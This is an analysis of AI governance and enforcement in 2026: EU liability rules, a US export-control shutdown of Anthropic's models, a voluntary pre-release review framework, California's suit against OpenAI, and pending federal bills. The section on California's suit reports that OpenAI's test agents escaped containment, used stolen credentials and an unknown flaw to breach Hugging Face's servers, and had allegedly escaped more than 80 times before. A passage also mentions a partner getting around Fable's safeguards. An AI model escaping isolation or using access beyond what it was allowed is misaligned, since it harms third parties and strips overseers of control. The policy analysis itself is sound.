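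The European Union is also tightening its liability rules. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes this too hard to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely.

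The directive sets no overall limit on compensation, but only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use exclusively for work. A hospital that lost money in a cyberattack could not claim under it. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped victims who had to prove fault, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Fault-based claims still depend on each country's law.

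The table classifies the main rules and the two American enforcement actions of 2026. It leaves out Illinois, whose statute has the same three parts as California's.

| Rule or action | Who pays for enforcement | When it acts | What it can stop | What it can collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State budget, in advance | After a violation | Nothing directly | Up to $1 million per violation |
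| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Levy on large developers, in advance | Mostly after a violation | Operation by a large developer that has not filed and paid | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; separate charges for not filing or paying |
| EU AI Act | EU budget, in advance | Mostly after a violation or a sign of serious risk | Sale of a model | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
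| EU Product Liability Directive, for products marketed after December 9, 2026 | Victims and courts, afterward | After harm | Nothing directly | Compensation, with no overall limit |
| US export controls | Federal budget, with staff hired for other work | Whenever officials see a danger | Foreign access; in June, all access | Nothing, if the company obeys |
| US voluntary framework | Federal budget | Up to 30 days before release | Nothing formally | Nothing |
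| California's suit against OpenAI | State budget, with lawyers assigned as needed | After the incident | Practices that a judge forbids | Profits from those practices |

New York's levy is the only pooled fund for enforcement in the table. The other rules rely on general budgets or on victims for enforcement, so officials could lose their funding even if developers were willing to pay for oversight.

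### The June withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to them for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

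The department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though it did not publish the order or its legal basis. That law lets officials privately notify a company by letter that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had regularly sent such letters about computer chips, but none as broad as this one.

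Export control law most clearly covers a model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run a copy. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly have affected foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. The law may also cover answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack. It probably does not cover all remote use. The House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law leaves a gap.

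The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon. By his account, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the method exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

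The order stopped access quickly and gave the government bargaining power. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that officials dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Access returned on July 1, after 19 days. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the models were safer when access returned.

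Anthropic says it has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating the severity of such flaws. An agreed scale might have settled much of the June dispute before the shutdown.

This was the kind of improvised emergency order described in the opening section, which takes few resources to issue. In June there was no published standard, no settled test of the danger and no established way for customers to object. If the order was a mistake, it could at least be reversed, because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. The order also did nothing about rival models, though Anthropic claimed that some had the same weakness.

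### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days to review their most advanced models before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. According to an analysis in Just Security, it could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

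OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on July 8. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. He also calls the arrangement de facto licensing in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

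A rough comparison shows why a company might give way. OpenAI accepted 12 days of limited release, while Anthropic lost all sales for 19 days. Counting only days, accepting the 12-day restriction is better if refusing carries more than a 63 percent chance of a 19-day shutdown. The real threshold is probably lower, because a limited release still brings in some money and a company that refuses cannot know how long a shutdown will last.

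Critics with very different politics agree that the arrangement works like licensing. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, says the June directive imposes the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed, with even less process. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Unlike most licensing systems, however, this one has no published criteria. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, but it was still unpublished when Conner wrote in October.

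Secrecy makes favoritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model, or holding back a company while its competitor goes ahead. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply chain risk after a contract dispute. Just Security notes speculation that officials had singled the company out for this reason. This speculation does not establish a motive, but published standards and a right of appeal would make such suspicions easier to test.

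Few of these critics oppose all government power to stop a model. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and suggests that Congress could authorize temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review. Only days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, along with protection against arbitrary decisions. OpenAI openly supported licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. RANE (2026) reports that in June the company said it did not want this process to become the long-term default.

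A statute would also have to survive free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, which would make a judge less likely to strike the system down after the government had come to rely on it.

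### California's suit against OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test, used stolen credentials and exploited an unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own.

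California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit followed on November 16, 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

Bonta makes two main claims, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. One is that OpenAI's practices endanger the public, which makes them a public nuisance under state law. The other is that OpenAI deceived people about its safety and security. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices.

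What OpenAI knew beforehand matters to both claims. The state alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*), and Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If the state can prove that OpenAI knew about earlier escapes, the company will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected this one, and its public assurances about safety will look worse. Much of the evidence is in OpenAI's own records, so the case depends heavily on what the company kept and what it must hand over.

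OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against instructions. If its competitors have the same problem, that may not excuse OpenAI, but it does limit what the lawsuit can achieve, because a court order against one company would not bind the others.

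The suit could cost OpenAI much more than a penalty under SB 53. Most of that law's reporting categories require physical harm, and the accounts of the break-in mention no deaths or injuries. Even for a proven violation, the penalty would be at most $1 million. Public nuisance law has no such limit, but the judge must decide what a safe test environment requires without a technical standard from the legislature.

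Making a company surrender its profits is also an imperfect deterrent. Suppose a company saves $50 million by skimping on containment and has a 50 percent chance of losing that money in court. On average, it still gains $25 million. The profits are hard to calculate in this case because the agents were taking a test, not serving customers. And the money would not automatically compensate Hugging Face, which might have to bring its own claim.

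The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. A court order could shift some of that cost to the company by requiring stronger isolation or better monitoring. Such an order would respond to a past incident but apply before the next one, so a successful suit would partly make the judge a regulator of one company.

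In August, before the suit, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. By then it had also drawn publicity, planned a stock market listing and received a joint letter from several states, so nobody can tell how much the prospect of liability influenced this decision.

The export-control letter took effect within hours, while California needed 118 days just to file its case. But the lawsuit made the allegations public and gave OpenAI a chance to contest them before a judge. Neither tool would likely have prevented the July break-in, because a lawsuit comes after the damage and an order against foreign access would not have stopped American employees from running an internal test.

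### Three federal proposals

The three main proposals in Congress would replace this mixture with a regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on December 4. Each bill would set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest toward licensing, because it would require approval before developers could release an advanced model. Private verification organizations would assess the models. Hashim and colleagues observe that the act would in effect formalize what the administration does now. This could answer the complaint that the current practice lacks legal authority, but not the objections to licensing itself. An AEI commentary warns that licensing can protect established companies from newcomers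 and adapts more slowly than standards that develop from industry practice.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on private verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. Supporters of the July version valued its flexibility. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted by Capitol Releases, argued that fixed rules would soon become outdated and that competing verifiers could keep up. His argument depends on verifiers staying independent of the developers they assess, the problem examined in the previous section.

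The bill's treatment of state law has changed twice. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that overriding state laws made it harmful overall. The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, but Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with Trahan, is no longer formally part of it, though the two are still talking.

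The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would combine advance review with liability after the fact. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

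The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require limits on how fast capabilities grow. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A fine or a release review cannot easily do this, because the concern is the pace of work inside the company, not any one product.

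The proposals would have applied differently to July's break-in. Approval before release would probably have come too late, because the agents were still being evaluated. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed that its test environment was insecure. But testing models before internal use is not enough if the test itself is dangerous, so the evaluators would also need authority over how companies isolate their tests. Under SAFE's liability rule, Hugging Face would have had a more direct claim for its losses, because it was a third party and OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions.

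Two other drafts raise the question of how serious harm must be before the law applies. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. If courts enforce it only after an injury, it will share the weaknesses of negligence law. Anthropic's draft uses thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, close to those in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Such thresholds are reasonable for deciding which dangers a developer must plan for, but much less suitable for deciding which accidents it must report, because the regulator would not hear about smaller failures that could warn of a larger one.

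### Money and time

Hashim and colleagues compare the powers of the three proposed regulators but do not mention how Congress would pay for them. The fee in the July version of FRONTIER would have paid only for its register. Unless a final law includes a broader levy, the regulator will depend on money that Congress can withhold in any year.

An approval system needs steadier funding than a power to impose fines. If a regulator that only imposes fines loses half its staff, it catches fewer violations, whereas a licensing agency must either delay releases or approve models it has not properly examined. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a blueprint for federal review, under which the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed.

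The number of reviews may be manageable. Suppose five developers each release six models a year and each review takes one team 30 days. One team could complete about 12 reviews a year, so three teams could handle all 30 models. If there were money for only one team, 18 models would have to wait or be released unreviewed. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry would.

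None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to propose a shutdown power, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a separate safety bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of them to advance.

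The White House is adding its own requirements. Hashim and colleagues report that a body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Congress has not passed a law requiring such audits.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the resident evaluators might not start until mid-2028. But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. For its first year and a half, the law would therefore mainly give the Commerce Department a clearer legal basis for stopping a model, as the department did in June.
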